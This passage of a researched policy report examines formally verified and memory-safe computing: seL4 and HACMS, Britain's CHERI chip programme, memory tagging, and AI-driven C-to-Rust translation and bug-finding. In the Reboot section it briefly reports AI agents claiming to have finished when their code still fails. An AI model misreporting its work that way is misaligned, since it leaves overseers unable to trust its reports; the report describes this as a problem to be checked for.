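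Hardware faults are another important gap in the proofs. The air team's report says the proofs do not cover Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. Side channels probably mattered less in HACMS than they would in a data centre that holds model weights. The HACMS attackers mainly wanted to seize or disrupt a vehicle, so a slow leak would have helped them only if it revealed something like a password. In the data centre, leaking the weights would itself be the theft, so a good result on a helicopter is weak evidence that the weights would be safe from side channels.

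CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, was one of two projects that persuaded DARPA to fund HACMS (the other was seL4). Fisher and colleagues describe how the programming-language researcher John Regehr tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found bugs even in CompCert. The bugs were in an unproved part of the compiler and in the model of the hardware, which the proof assumed was accurate. After six years of processor time, Regehr had found no case where the verified part produced wrong code, though every other compiler tested had such errors.

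HACMS also changed several things at once. The original quadcopter had an unencrypted radio link, and the original helicopter did not properly check who was sending it commands. Any competent redesign would have stopped some of the first attacks. To measure what the proofs added, the red team would have had to attack the same redesign on an ordinary kernel. The closest test was a demonstration in April 2017, in which attackers took over a quadcopter whose unverified software had a flaw in its isolation of Linux, then failed against the verified version. Because the organisers knew about the flaw, the demonstration shows how much damage faulty isolation can do, but not how often unverified isolation is faulty.

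HACMS still provides much better evidence than most security claims have. The attackers were professionals with the source code, weeks to work and, in the later tests, a foothold inside the machine. But they worked before AI could search code for flaws. Ammann reports that in 2026 an AI model found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Such a search should find little in code with a correct proof, and would be more likely to find flaws in the code and hardware around it.

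### Finding users

NICTA released seL4 as open-source software in 2014. During the last phase of HACMS, researchers studied how to use the programme's methods in small ground robots, driverless military trucks, ship controls, networked weapons and satellites. Fisher and colleagues hoped military buyers would start to demand proofs, so that contractors would learn to produce them and then use those skills on products such as insulin pumps.

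DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a large hackers' conference, in August 2021. According to Gernot Heiser (2021), who led the research group behind seL4, the kernel "comprehensively" defeated the hackers. This was a weaker test than the red team's because it lasted a few days rather than six weeks.

Demand has grown slowly. DARPA's case study reports that the HACMS tools have moved into parts of the US government and into defence and commercial industry, but it names no products on sale. Heiser's article *seL4* (June 2026) also reports that the kernel is used in security- and safety-critical systems, and discusses practical obstacles to using it. According to DARPA's *Ushering in the new era of cyber resilience* (2025), the agency gathered more than 300 people from government, universities and industry in June 2025 to "kickstart a new market for formal methods". Eight years after HACMS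 ended, DARPA evidently did not think such a market existed. The makers of A1 systems had the same problem, although seL4 has the advantage of being free.

The seL4 Foundation, a membership organisation, now supports the kernel. In announcing version 17, the foundation warns that programs using seL4 directly will need changes. It also reports security fixes in Microkit, a toolkit for building systems on seL4, so users still have to install patches for the software around the verified kernel.

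Experts in formal methods are scarce as well. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that the world had fewer than 5,000. DARPA's successor programme, PROVERS, is meant to help engineers without this expertise. DARPA's *PROVERS* describes tools that would guide them towards software that is easy to verify, and would reduce the work of repairing proofs when the code changes.

One PROVERS project, INSPECTA, grew out of the HACMS air team's work. Its members include Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, and Proofcraft, a verification company. Collins Aerospace (2025) reported that the project had run its software for coordinating several drones on seL4, in a simulation that included the real computer hardware, and that the drones had completed a surveillance mission. The drone software ran unmodified inside a virtual machine, so seL4 controlled its inputs and outputs, but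 nobody had verified the software itself. Boeing had reached much the same point with the Little Bird by 2014, when it ran the helicopter's original software in a virtual machine on seL4. PROVERS has not yet shown that engineers at a defence contractor can write proofs about their own code and keep them working as the code changes.

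## Britain's CHERI programme for memory-safe chips

The HACMS air team wrote much of the quadcopter's software in a new memory-safe language. CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) is an attempt to give existing C and C++ programs similar protection by changing the processor they run on. The University of Cambridge and SRI International have developed it since 2010, at first with DARPA funding. One of its leaders was Peter Neumann, who had worked on SRI's unfinished Provably Secure Operating System in the 1970s. In 2019, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main research funder, began a much larger programme to turn the research into commercial chips.

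### From pointers to capabilities

A program refers to a place in memory with a pointer. On an ordinary chip, a pointer is just a numeric address, and the processor has no record of its intended use. These chips typically control access to memory only in pages of 4,096 bytes, so one part of a program can usually read everything that belongs to the other parts.

CHERI replaces the pointer with a capability, which holds an address and three other things:

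- bounds, the range of addresses for which the program may use it;
- permissions, such as reading, writing or running the contents as code;
- a validity tag, a single bit showing that the capability is genuine, which the chip keeps where programs cannot write to it directly.

The seL4 kernel also uses capabilities, but it manages them itself, and they mostly govern what whole programs may do. A CHERI processor checks a capability every time a program accesses memory.

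When the computer starts, its first program receives capabilities that cover all of memory. Every later capability comes from an existing one and has the same rights or fewer. If a program writes ordinary data over a stored capability, perhaps to widen its bounds, the chip clears the tag and the capability stops working. This is why the chip company SCI Semiconductor can say in *CHERIoT and Rust on ICENI* (2026) that pointers "cannot be forged".

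Suppose a computer that manages keypad locks stores a visitor's name in a 16-byte buffer at addresses 1,600 to 1,615, and the four-digit door code happens to be stored next, at 1,616 to 1,619. The program sends the name back on request, but doesn't check the length given in the request. An attacker who requests 20 bytes can therefore read the door code as well.

On an ordinary chip, the program reads 20 bytes starting at address 1,600. The processor allows every read because all 20 addresses lie in the program's own memory. The last four bytes are the door code. The program keeps running normally, and its owner has no sign that anything went wrong.

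On a CHERI chip, the program holds a capability with a valid tag, permission to read, and bounds from 1,600 up to but not including 1,616. Before reading the byte at address *a*, the processor checks that the tag is valid, that the permissions include reading, and that 1,600 ≤ *a* < 1,616. The first 16 reads pass. The seventeenth is at 1,616, so the processor blocks it and interrupts the program before it can read any digit of the code.

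The attacker can still crash the program this way, which is better than revealing the code but could be serious in a medical device. The bounds also normally surround a whole object, so if the programmer had stored the name and the code in a single record, one capability would usually cover both and the read would succeed. Compilers can set tighter bounds, but this breaks some programs.

CHERI needs an extra step to protect memory that a program has freed, because an old capability for that memory still has a valid tag and bounds. The system has to find and revoke these capabilities before it reuses the memory. CHERIoT, a version of CHERI for small devices, includes hardware for this.

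### Compartments

Code on a CHERI chip can use only the memory for which it can reach a capability, so engineers can divide a program into compartments by starting each part with different capabilities. The code that decodes pictures, for instance, could have access only to the incoming file and the space for the finished picture. An attacker who took over this code with a malicious picture could corrupt the result but could not reach the user's passwords. Compartments call each other through sealed capabilities, which the holder can use only to enter another compartment at an approved point.

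The partition around the Little Bird's camera software held a whole copy of Linux, whereas a CHERI compartment can be as small as a single library. Neither stops hijacked code from sending false data to programs that rely on it. CHERI's compartments are also less developed than its memory protection, according to RSM UK Consulting's *CHERI Adoption and Diffusion Research* (2024), a market study for the British government.

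### Speed and old code

A capability on a 64-bit chip is 128 bits, twice the size of an ordinary pointer, so programs need more memory and fill the processor's caches sooner. The Cambridge team measured the effect on Morello, the prototype that Arm built for the British programme. Some programs slowed down considerably, partly because Arm had adapted an existing processor and some of its optimisations did not work well with capabilities. The team estimated in 2023 that a mature design would be about 2 to 3% slower on a standard set of tests. That is a small slowdown for the protection, but the estimate comes from CHERI's inventors and concerns a processor that nobody has built.

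Most C and C++ code must be recompiled for CHERI but needs few changes. In one trial, a single engineer took three months to adapt about six million lines of open-source desktop software and changed about 1,600 of them (roughly 0.026%). Programs that manage their own memory or generate machine code as they run are harder to adapt, and web browsers do both.

### What was proved about Morello

In 2022 researchers from Cambridge, Edinburgh and Arm published a proof about Morello's instruction set, as defined in Arm's official description of what each instruction does. They showed that code cannot obtain more access than its existing capabilities allow, unless it passes control to other code through an approved entry point. As in the keypad lock proof, no single instruction can increase the code's access, so no sequence of instructions can. The proof was difficult because Arm's description ran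 to 62,000 lines and covered every feature of a modern processor.

The researchers finished while Arm was still developing the chip, so they could report mistakes before manufacture. But their proof covers the instruction set, and Arm relied on testing to show that the circuits followed it. The proof also doesn't cover side channels or whether a compiler gives each capability the right bounds. UKRI's *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025), the official assessment of the programme, praises the "formal verification of the Arm Morello platform". A buyer could take this to mean that the circuits were verified too, as buyers of Britain's VIPER chip might have done in the 1980s.

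Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge later verified the circuit design of CHERIoT-Ibex, a much smaller processor core, against the instruction set. SCI uses this core in its first chip, along with its own features.

### Digital Security by Design

The government announced Digital Security by Design in January 2019, with £70 million of public money and at least £117 million expected from industry. Later official totals range from "over £80 million" to £200 million, presumably because some count only public money and others include industry's share. The UKRI evaluation lists the main grants.

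| Work | Public money (£ million) |
|---|---|
| Morello prototype, led by Arm with Cambridge and Edinburgh | 37.5 |
| Nine academic research projects | 9.6 |
| Software and programming tools | 8.2 |
| Five industrial trials, including cars and utilities | 6.0 |
| A first industrial trial at the online retailer The Hut Group | 5.8 |
| Social science research on adoption | 3.6 |
| Lending test boards to companies | 1.8 |

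More than half of this paid for Morello. *Is digital security by design possible?*, a University of Cambridge comment from the time of the launch, noted that £70 million was tiny beside Apple's annual revenue of $229 billion. It said the money could still make a difference because large technology companies focus on the next quarter's earnings and their own part of the industry, whereas CHERI needs hardware and software companies to change together.

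### What the evaluation found

The consultancy RSM carried out both the evaluation and the government's market study. The evaluation did not estimate what would have happened without the programme, because RSM and UKRI had agreed early on that they could not find a fair comparison group. There were few funded projects, and rejected applicants were unlikely to attempt anything similar alone. RSM instead used contribution analysis. It set out the steps by which the money was supposed to lead to safer products, then looked for evidence that each step had happened. For the final report, it interviewed 25 people, of whom 21 had received awards and only two were outside experts.

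This method can show that a step happened but not how much the programme contributed to it. RSM also justified the lack of a comparison partly by asserting that the industry would not have produced new security hardware unaided, a claim that is one of the main things an evaluation should test.

The funded projects had good research results, producing 209 publications and more than 31 pieces of software. RSM also reports 54 master's and doctoral degrees, against a target of 30 PhDs and MPhils (research master's degrees). Only 23 of the 54 were PhDs, so the programme met the target if at least seven of the 31 master's degrees were MPhils.

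The programme also produced three kinds of test board, including Morello. In a survey, 80% of respondents rated Morello positively for possible use in their products, but fewer than the programme's target of 200 companies did so. No commercial product was on the market when RSM finished its evaluation, so RSM could not measure any effect on cyberattacks, exports or productivity. RSM's evidence on productivity includes a survey in which all six businesses that replied thought CHERI could help.

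The most impressive figure is £238 million of private investment, more than twice the target. It has three main parts.

- About £132 million is "aligned" investment, which means companies' spending on related work without a grant. Microsoft, Google and Amazon are among the contributors.
- Another £102 million is extra spending on funded projects, mostly by Arm on Morello.
- Companies formally pledged the remaining £4.4 million as their share of project costs.

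UKRI counts aligned spending as prompted by the programme. This may be true of much of the £132 million, but Arm had been working with Cambridge since 2014, and firms such as Microsoft have their own reasons to want safer chips. Some of the smaller sums are estimates. For example, UKRI valued the time people spent trying out Morello boards by multiplying 540 months of work by typical programmers' pay. But RSM considers the total conservative, because several companies that had invested heavily would not disclose how much.

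The programme's longer-term target was £800 million of private investment by 2027. Companies told UKRI that they expected to spend another £190 million, which would bring the total to about £429 million. RSM still thought the target was attainable if a CHERI chip reached the market.

RSM also counts £30 million from other parts of government as a success because it exceeded the £6 million target. This money is an additional cost to taxpayers and brings public spending to about £100 million.

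### Chips wait for customers, and customers for chips

The programme's case for public money was that chip makers would not build CHERI hardware until there was software for it, and software companies would not write that software until the hardware existed. Customers knew too little about the risks to ask for either. Morello partly solved this problem by giving programmers a CHERI computer before any was on sale.

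Under the original plan, Arm would next include CHERI in its standard designs, and from there it would spread to phones. RSM UK Consulting thought this unlikely in the near term. CHERI would have to compete for space on the chip with features that consumers notice, and phone companies would have to update a vast amount of software. Arm, Apple, Google and Microsoft already knew about CHERI, so better publicity would not help much.

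The evaluation calls the software work needed for this route "prohibitive", although it also says that adopting CHERI requires minimal code changes. Both can be true because each program may need only a few changed lines, but somebody has to recompile and test every program, including apps from thousands of other companies. A phone maker would have to pay for much of this work before it had anything to sell.

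The market study found other sectors slow to adopt CHERI as well. Telecoms companies keep expensive equipment for years, although CHERI might eventually save them money on maintenance, and recompiling their code for it would take less effort than rewriting it in Rust. Car makers have complicated supply chains and face different regulations in each country.

RSM expected the first buyers to be makers of embedded systems, the small computers inside products such as industrial controllers. Their chips are simpler and cheaper to design, and a new product may have little existing software to convert. Patching equipment that stays in service for a long time is also expensive.

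In September 2022, Microsoft adapted CHERI for microcontrollers, which are small processors, using the open RISC-V instruction set. The company was involved in the wider programme but did this work outside the programme's funded projects. UKRI then paid the non-profit lowRISC to make test boards for the new design. This change of plan was sensible, but it means that the CHERI chips now closest to market are based on Microsoft's design, while the programme's largest grant went to Arm's.

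RSM recommended that government departments ask for memory safety when they buy technology and say clearly which methods count. People interviewed for the later evaluation doubted that the government could insist on CHERI itself. Any such rule would help only if departments followed it, and American agencies failed to follow similar rules in the 1980s.

### Memory tagging, the cheaper rival

Phone makers have begun to use a simpler technique, Arm's Memory Tagging Extension, which was announced in 2018. It divides memory into 16-byte blocks and gives each block one of 16 tags. Each pointer also carries a tag, in bits that would otherwise go unused, and the processor checks that the pointer's tag matches the block's.

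In the keypad example, the name fills exactly one block, which might have tag 5, while the block with the door code has tag 9. The seventeenth read then fails, as it does on a CHERI chip. But if the name buffer were only ten bytes long, a program could read six bytes too far without leaving the block, and the chip would not detect the error. Tag checks also depend on chance, while CHERI's bounds check is deterministic. An attacker who can point the program at an arbitrary block has roughly a one in 16 chance that its tag will match, and can keep trying if the program restarts after each crash.

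Tagging is easier to adopt than CHERI because pointers stay the same length and most programs run without changes. The tags take four bits for every 16 bytes, about 3% of memory. Google offered tagging as an option on its Pixel 8 phones in 2023. In 2024 researchers showed that attackers could sometimes discover the tags through a side channel. Apple designed a stronger version to resist such leaks. Since September 2025, its iPhone 17 models have used it at all times for the core of the operating system and many important programs. Neither company's version provides compartments like CHERI's.

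Apple's decision counts against the evaluation's claim that no single organisation had a commercial motive to solve the problem. But Apple is unusual because it designs both the chip and the operating system, so it does not have to wait for anyone else. Its decision also makes CHERI harder to sell, since a phone maker can now compare CHERI with a cheaper method that stops many of the same attacks.

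### The money after 2025

In May 2025 the technology department invited bids for "managed deployment" of CHERI, in which suppliers would put complete, tested systems to work in critical national infrastructure. In November it joined UKRI's business arm, Innovate UK, in offering up to £21 million more. UKRI's *£21 million backing for technology to stop cyberattackers* explains that almost £15 million was for three companies developing CHERI hardware:

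- EnSilica, for a networking chip for vehicles and factories;
- SCI Semiconductor, for a faster microcontroller;
- lowRISC, for a larger processor core that can run Linux.

Another £6.1 million went to five projects on software and tools. One aims to bring security features developed for CHERI into FreeBSD, a widely used operating system.

The UKRI announcement also says that CHERI blocks "up to 70% of the most common cyberattacks". The evaluation, however, states that memory errors make up around 70% of reported vulnerabilities and that CHERI can deal with 70% of known memory-safety vulnerabilities. If both figures are right, CHERI would deal with about half of all reported vulnerabilities (70% of 70%). Its effect on attacks could be smaller still, because many attackers steal a password or deceive an employee without exploiting a memory error.

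The newest support comes from the government's AI Hardware Plan. The Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026) announced a Secure Hardware Lab in December 2026, which lowRISC will run as part of an £18 million Hardware Security R&D Programme. The lab will help British companies develop hardware more resistant to cyberattack. The announcement does not mention CHERI, but the lab will probably work on it, given lowRISC's record.

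### Is a CHERI chip on sale?

Codasip, a processor design company, announced the first commercial version of CHERI in October 2023, but customers still could not buy it when RSM completed its evaluation in July 2025. SCI Semiconductor, founded to sell CHERI microcontrollers, has come closest to bringing a CHERI chip to market. Its first ICENI chip was due in the second half of 2025, according to an April press release carried by The Manila Times (2025). By November, CHERIoT (2025), the open-source project behind the design, reported that the first chips were on their way from the factory and that mass production would begin in 2026.

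The chips had arrived by March 2026, when an SCI founder showed a working example in CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026). Until then, most CHERIoT development had relied on simulators and reprogrammable test chips, according to the CHERI Alliance's *ICENI*.

*SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M* (Today's Startup News, 2026) reported that SCI had more than £2 million in orders by September and that its chief executive called demand "overwhelming". SCI also had £7.7 million in government contracts, so the state was still a much larger source of business than those orders. In November, *SCI Semiconductor* (Hackett, 2026) described the company as still "developing" its ICENI chips.

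Customers can therefore order a CHERI microcontroller, and the distributor EPS Global lists the ICENI family on its *SCI Semiconductors* page. But SCI has not announced large-scale shipments or named any finished product that contains one of the chips. A wait of this length is normal for a new chip, and it is less dangerous than it was for SCOMP because a controller may stay in a factory for 20 years.

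RISC-V International, which maintains the RISC-V instruction set, is working on a common standard for CHERI. If it succeeds, software companies could write software for several makers' chips at once and would have less reason to wait for SCI or any other chipmaker to become large.

### CHERI and AI chips

None of this protects the accelerators that train and run large AI models. The closest CHERI product is SCI's next microcontroller, which will include Kelvin, a small machine-learning processor designed by Google. Kelvin is meant for tasks such as recognising sounds or images on the device, and is far too small to hold a frontier model. Cambridge researchers have added CHERI to an experimental graphics-style processor, but no maker of data-centre accelerators has announced a product that uses CHERI.

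CHERI could reach AI data centres sooner through the small chips that manage and protect servers. lowRISC plans to use its CHERI core in future versions of OpenTitan, an open design for a chip that checks a computer's software as it starts and can hold the keys for attestation. Memory safety would be valuable there because an attacker who takes over such a chip may be able to make a compromised server appear secure. The model weights would still pass through accelerators and ordinary processors that have no CHERI protection.

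## Converting old C code to Rust: TRACTOR and the Great Refactor

CHERI leaves old C programs almost unchanged and relies on new chips to catch their memory errors. The alternative is to rewrite the programs in a memory-safe language, usually Rust, and run them on existing chips. Hurley (2024) cites a report by several countries' agencies that found memory-unsafe code in 52% of 172 critical open-source projects. Rewriting by hand is slow, and few engineers know Rust well, but AI models might do the work cheaply. DARPA began funding research on this in 2024. The Great Refactor, proposed in 2025, would use AI to rewrite 100 million lines of open-source code.

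### What C allows and Rust forbids

C lets a program read or write any address it can compute. The C standard also leaves the results of many mistakes undefined, so a compiler may do anything with a program that makes one.

Suppose the keypad lock's computer keeps a record for each visitor. When a visitor leaves, one part of the program deletes the record and frees its memory, but the part that runs the display still has a pointer to that memory. If the system reuses the memory for a door code, the display may show the code to whoever is standing there. A C compiler will normally accept this program.

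Rust's compiler would reject it. In Rust, every piece of data has a single owner, and the program frees the memory when the owner has finished with it. Other parts of the program can borrow the data under two conditions. No loan may outlast the owner, and while one part is borrowing the data to change it, no other part may use it. The display's loan would break the first condition by outlasting the record. Rust arrays also carry their lengths, so a program that tries to read the twentieth byte of a 16-byte name stops with an error, much as it would on a CHERI chip.

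These rules exclude some sound programs, and code that controls hardware directly often cannot be written within them. Rust therefore lets programmers use raw C-style pointers at their own risk inside blocks marked with the keyword "unsafe", which reviewers can at least search for. Dan Wallach, the DARPA manager who launched the agency's Rust programme, calls the keyword an "escape hatch".

A literal translation from C to Rust has to use unsafe blocks almost everywhere. C source code usually does not record how long an array is, which part of the program should free it, or which other pointers lead to it. Rust's compiler needs this information, but a tool that converts code line by line doesn't have it, so it turns each C pointer into a raw Rust pointer in an unsafe block. The result compiles but keeps the original's memory errors. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes the output of c2rust, one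 such tool, as unsafe and highly verbose.

### TRACTOR

DARPA announced TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) in July 2024. In DARPA's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities Once and For All* (2024), Wallach said that chatbots could already translate C into Rust, with results that were "often very good, but not always". The programme aims to match the quality and style of a skilled Rust developer, so that people can maintain the new code.

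DARPA has divided the work among several teams. *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt) reports a $5 million award to four universities, led by Wisconsin–Madison. They aim to prove that the translated program does what the original did. Aarno Labs (2025) announced an award for Tenjin, a tool that tidies up the C code before translating it in stages. Galois, which created the Ivory language for HACMS, is working with three partners on a translator that combines AI with conventional program analysis.

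The tools differ in detail, but a typical one would handle a C function that copies a visitor's name to the lock's display roughly as follows.

1. **Analyse.** The tool examines the whole program to recover what the C leaves out. It might find that every caller supplies a 16-byte array and that the function never frees it.
2. **Translate.** An AI model, a set of fixed rules or both produce a Rust function that borrows the array along with its length.
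3. **Compile.** If the compiler rejects the code, the tool tries again. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* describes adding one line that makes the compiler reject unsafe blocks as well.
4. **Compare behaviour.** The tool runs the C and the Rust on the same inputs and looks for differences in their output.
5. **Review.** An engineer settles the remaining questions, such as what the new program should do with a 20-byte name, which the old one copied over whatever came next in memory.

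The last question has no standard answer. The Rust version could stop with an error, cut the name short or reproduce the old behaviour with unsafe code. In *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators*, Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues (2026) consider silently changing the behaviour the worst option, but they do not think the best choice is clear.

Okhravi and colleagues work at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which tests the teams' tools for DARPA. The laboratory counts a translation as correct if its output matches the C program's on every test, but does not claim to have proved the two equivalent. The teams see some of the test programs six months in advance, while others stay hidden. The first set of programs avoided the features that are hardest to express in Rust, such as memory that a program requests and frees as it runs, but the second set includes them. There are also three larger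 projects, the biggest of which is a version of libgit2, a library for managing code, with about 100,000 lines.

The laboratory measures safety by counting the operations that Rust permits only in unsafe code. Some are unavoidable, because a library that C programs will still call has to accept raw C pointers. The usual solution is a thin unsafe wrapper around a safe function. In at least one case, a team's translation included a safe function, but the unsafe wrapper never called it and did all the work itself.

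The laboratory has published results for the first set. According to *ORBIT* (2026), a paper about another translator, the results cover 150 programs and give overall failure rates and types of failure, but do not show which team failed on which program. Outsiders therefore cannot use them to compare the teams' methods in detail.

### Six interpreters

The most detailed evidence on larger programs comes from outside TRACTOR's reports. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), Wang, Paulsen and colleagues at Amazon and the National University of Singapore describe Reboot, a system they used to translate six interpreters, which are programs that run code written in another language such as JavaScript. Interpreters often process code from strangers, so memory errors in them are especially dangerous.

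Reboot first removes features from the C program until almost nothing is left. The JavaScript interpreter mujs went through 16 such reductions, ending with a version that could only print a piece of text. Reboot translates the smallest version into Rust, then restores the features in turn, testing the whole program each time. Several AI agents share the work, and some check the others because an agent may report that it has finished when its code still fails.

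The interpreters ranged from 6,000 to 23,000 lines. Translating each one took 28 to 90 hours and cost $460 to $1,780. A person had to step in one to 11 times per program, for about five minutes each time, usually to clarify a goal or get a stuck agent moving again. All six translations passed every test that Reboot had been given. Most ran about 28 to 51% slower than the originals, a much larger slowdown than the 2 to 3% that CHERI's inventors expect from a mature chip.

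Wang and colleagues also wrote tests that they withheld from Reboot, and the translations passed between 62% and 92% of them. AI can therefore produce a promising draft with few human interventions, but somebody still has to find and correct the remaining mistakes before anyone can rely on the program.

TRACTOR's version of libgit2 is more than four times as long as Reboot's largest interpreter, but only a thousandth of the Great Refactor's target.

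### Faulty translations that passed

Most translation tools come with a success rate based on their own checks. Hassnain (2026) examined those checks in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* by re-testing nearly 1,000 translations from eleven research tools. He ran the C and Rust versions on the same inputs and counted a difference only where the C standard defines the original's behaviour.

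All eleven tools had released faulty translations. Hassnain found defects in 126 translations, about 13% of the total, and the tools' own checks had passed 86 of them. In 81 of these 86 cases, the check had never compared the original and the translation on an input that would reveal the mistake. For example, a function that calculates hexagonal numbers returned 9 instead of 15 yet passed two checks, one of which could never reach the line meant to compare the answers. Another tool's version of a standard utility printed the last three lines of a file when the user asked for the last three bytes.

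One of the tools, ACTOR, had translated a DARPA test collection. Hassnain found 26 faulty translations that ACTOR's developers had counted as correct because they passed the collection's hidden tests. More than half of these differed from the original C only in how they read numbers, for example by rejecting a number with a space in front of it. Many users would never notice, but a program that depended on the old behaviour could stop working.

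Some of the tools date from 2024, and newer AI models should make fewer mistakes. But even with a better model, a check will miss bugs if it omits the inputs that expose them. Hassnain's tests also missed some, catching between 20% and 91% of the bugs he planted, depending on the tool, so the real number of defects is probably higher than he found. A proof covering every input, which Britain's Safeguarded AI programme wants AI to write, would remove this uncertainty.

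### The Great Refactor

In August 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, published *The Great Refactor*, Bradley and Sastry's plan to use such tools to convert 100 million lines of widely used open-source code before 2030. A focused research organisation would choose the libraries, translate them with the best available AI, check the results and persuade people to use them. Bradley and Sastry prefer this to another DARPA programme because an independent body could recruit more easily, take private money and change its methods as AI improves. They budget $98 million over five years.

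| Item | Cost over five years ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 43 staff, including benefits and taxes | 69.9 |
| Grants to open-source maintainers | 10.0 |
| Rent, insurance, travel and other overheads | 8.3 |
| AI services | 5.0 |
| Red teams and rewards for finding bugs | 5.0 |

Bradley and Sastry ask the US government for $100 million in the plan's summary but only $50–75 million in its detailed recommendations. The smaller figure is probably the real request, because they expect companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon to provide 30–40% of the money, which would leave the government paying $60–70 million of a $100 million total. The web version, IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025), names no funder and belongs to a series of projects that "need people to build them".

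The budget for AI looks a little low but reasonable. Reboot's six translations cost between 6 and 13 cents a line, which would come to $6–13 million for 100 million lines, and AI prices have been falling.

The plan for checking the code is much less convincing. The budget includes 15 Rust engineers to validate translations. To cover 100 million lines in five years, each would have to approve about 6,000 lines per working day, far more than anyone can review carefully. Almost all the checking would have to be automatic, and Hassnain's results show how easily automatic checks can miss mistakes. The proposal says existing tests may not be enough and promises a stronger validation system, but that system would be the hardest part of the project to build.

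The choice of libraries makes the problem worse. Bradley and Sastry want to start with code that has few maintainers but enough tests to validate a translation. These requirements will often conflict, because overworked maintainers put off writing tests.

### Is $2 billion in savings plausible?

Bradley and Sastry estimate that the project would save about $2 billion. They assume that attackers exploit 0.5% of flaws at an average cost of $4.8 million each, that a flaw costs $3,000 to fix, and that 70% of flaws are memory errors. They don't state how many flaws they expect in the code, but their other figures imply a number.

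On these assumptions, the average flaw causes 0.005 × $4.8 million = $24,000 of damage and costs $3,000 to fix, a total of $27,000. Rust prevents only the memory errors, so converting the code saves an average of 0.7 × $27,000 = $18,900 per flaw. For the conversion to save $2 billion, the code would need to contain about 106,000 flaws, or one for every 950 lines. About 74,000 of these would be memory errors, or 740 per million lines.

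We can check this inferred density against two other figures. Vander Stoep estimated that Android's older C and C++ code had about 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines. Reboot put 20 of mujs's past vulnerabilities back into the program to test whether translation would remove the memory errors among them, and it did. Twenty vulnerabilities in 17,000 lines is about 1,200 per million, though mujs is a single program and a risky kind. Both comparisons suggest that the implied density is about right for all the flaws found in a C program over its lifetime.

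But developers had already fixed the flaws in mujs before the experiment, and translating a program saves nothing on flaws that no longer exist. Old, heavily used libraries may have far fewer flaws left. Even so, the project needs only about 5% of the estimated savings to cover its costs, so one remaining flaw in every 19,000 lines would be enough if the other assumptions held.

The average cost of an attack is a weaker assumption, because a flaw in a popular library can affect thousands of organisations at once. Bradley and Sastry cite a cost of at least $500 million for Heartbleed, a memory error found in the encryption library OpenSSL in 2014. One such flaw would account for a quarter of the total savings they estimate. The benefit may depend largely on whether the project converts the library containing the next such flaw before attackers find the flaw.

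The estimate also excludes losses from faulty translations and assumes that users will adopt the new code. It assumes that without the project, each flaw would remain until somebody paid $3,000 to fix it, though AI may already be changing that.

### Finding and patching flaws in place

AI can also search old C code for flaws and suggest patches, leaving the program in the language its maintainers know. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that Britain's AI Security Institute found substantially more capable at cyberattacks than earlier ones, according to the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026). Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic has let selected organisations use Mythos to find and fix flaws before attackers do. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* (2026) lists Microsoft, Apple and Amazon's cloud business among the participants.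 These companies can afford good security engineers anyway, so the public benefit depends on how much the work helps the small libraries that the Great Refactor targets.

The British government has tried the same approach on its own software. In the first pilot, nine public organisations used AI models to search code they had already published. The government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings for £13,000 in model charges, or about £32 each, not counting staff time. One team put each codebase through six AI stages, with each stage challenging the one before, and then had a person check the results.

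By December 2026, two pilots had produced 1,352 findings in 548 collections of code from 18 departments (Chapman, *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences*, 2026). The government has set aside another £24 million to expand the work. Officials say they have fixed all the critical flaws and seen no evidence that anyone exploited any of the 1,352, but they have not published how many were critical. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) refers to "potential" vulnerabilities, and other safeguards already covered some of the first pilot's findings. The number of serious vulnerabilities could therefore be much smaller than 1,352.

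The government describes only one flaw in detail. An outsider could post a specially written comment on a public code page, and the automated system behind a government service would run part of it as a command. Rewriting the service in Rust would not have helped, because the flaw did not involve memory. Translation removes only memory errors, which are very common, while a search for flaws can catch mistakes of every kind.

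But a search leaves in place any flaws it misses, whereas safe Rust rules out memory errors whether or not anyone has found them. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a test in which the company Echo had three AI models examine the same three open-source projects. After removing duplicates and false alarms, Echo had 121 potential flaws. Only one was found by all three models, and 100 came from a single model. If each model had found most of the flaws, their lists would have overlapped much more, so there are probably many others that none of them found.

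Patches can also be wrong. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested two AI models on six difficult flaws and found that they seldom repaired one completely without changing the program's other behaviour. The patches often blocked only some of the ways to reach the flaw, or passed the tests without removing the cause. The researchers chose hard cases, so AI probably handles routine fixes better than these results suggest. Unlike a bad patch, which affects a few lines, a bad translation can change behaviour anywhere in the program.

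Google has taken a third route with Android, writing new code in Rust and leaving most of the old code alone. Bradley and Sastry note that memory errors fell from 76% to 24% of Android's vulnerabilities in six years. That drop came mainly from Google's approach, which is a good reason not to convert 100 million lines indiscriminately. Translation makes the most sense for small programs that read files or messages from untrusted sources, where one memory error can let an attacker in, and where engineers can run the old and new versions side by side on huge numbers of inputs.

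### Persuading people to switch

Wallach (2026) predicted in a conference talk that open-source developers and defence contractors would be "enthusiastic adopters" of good automatic conversion. Bradley and Sastry are less sure about maintainers of existing libraries, because many do not know Rust well and some prefer the language they are used to. Bradley and Sastry expect this resistance to fade as Rust spreads, and besides the grants, their plan includes five staff to help developers switch.

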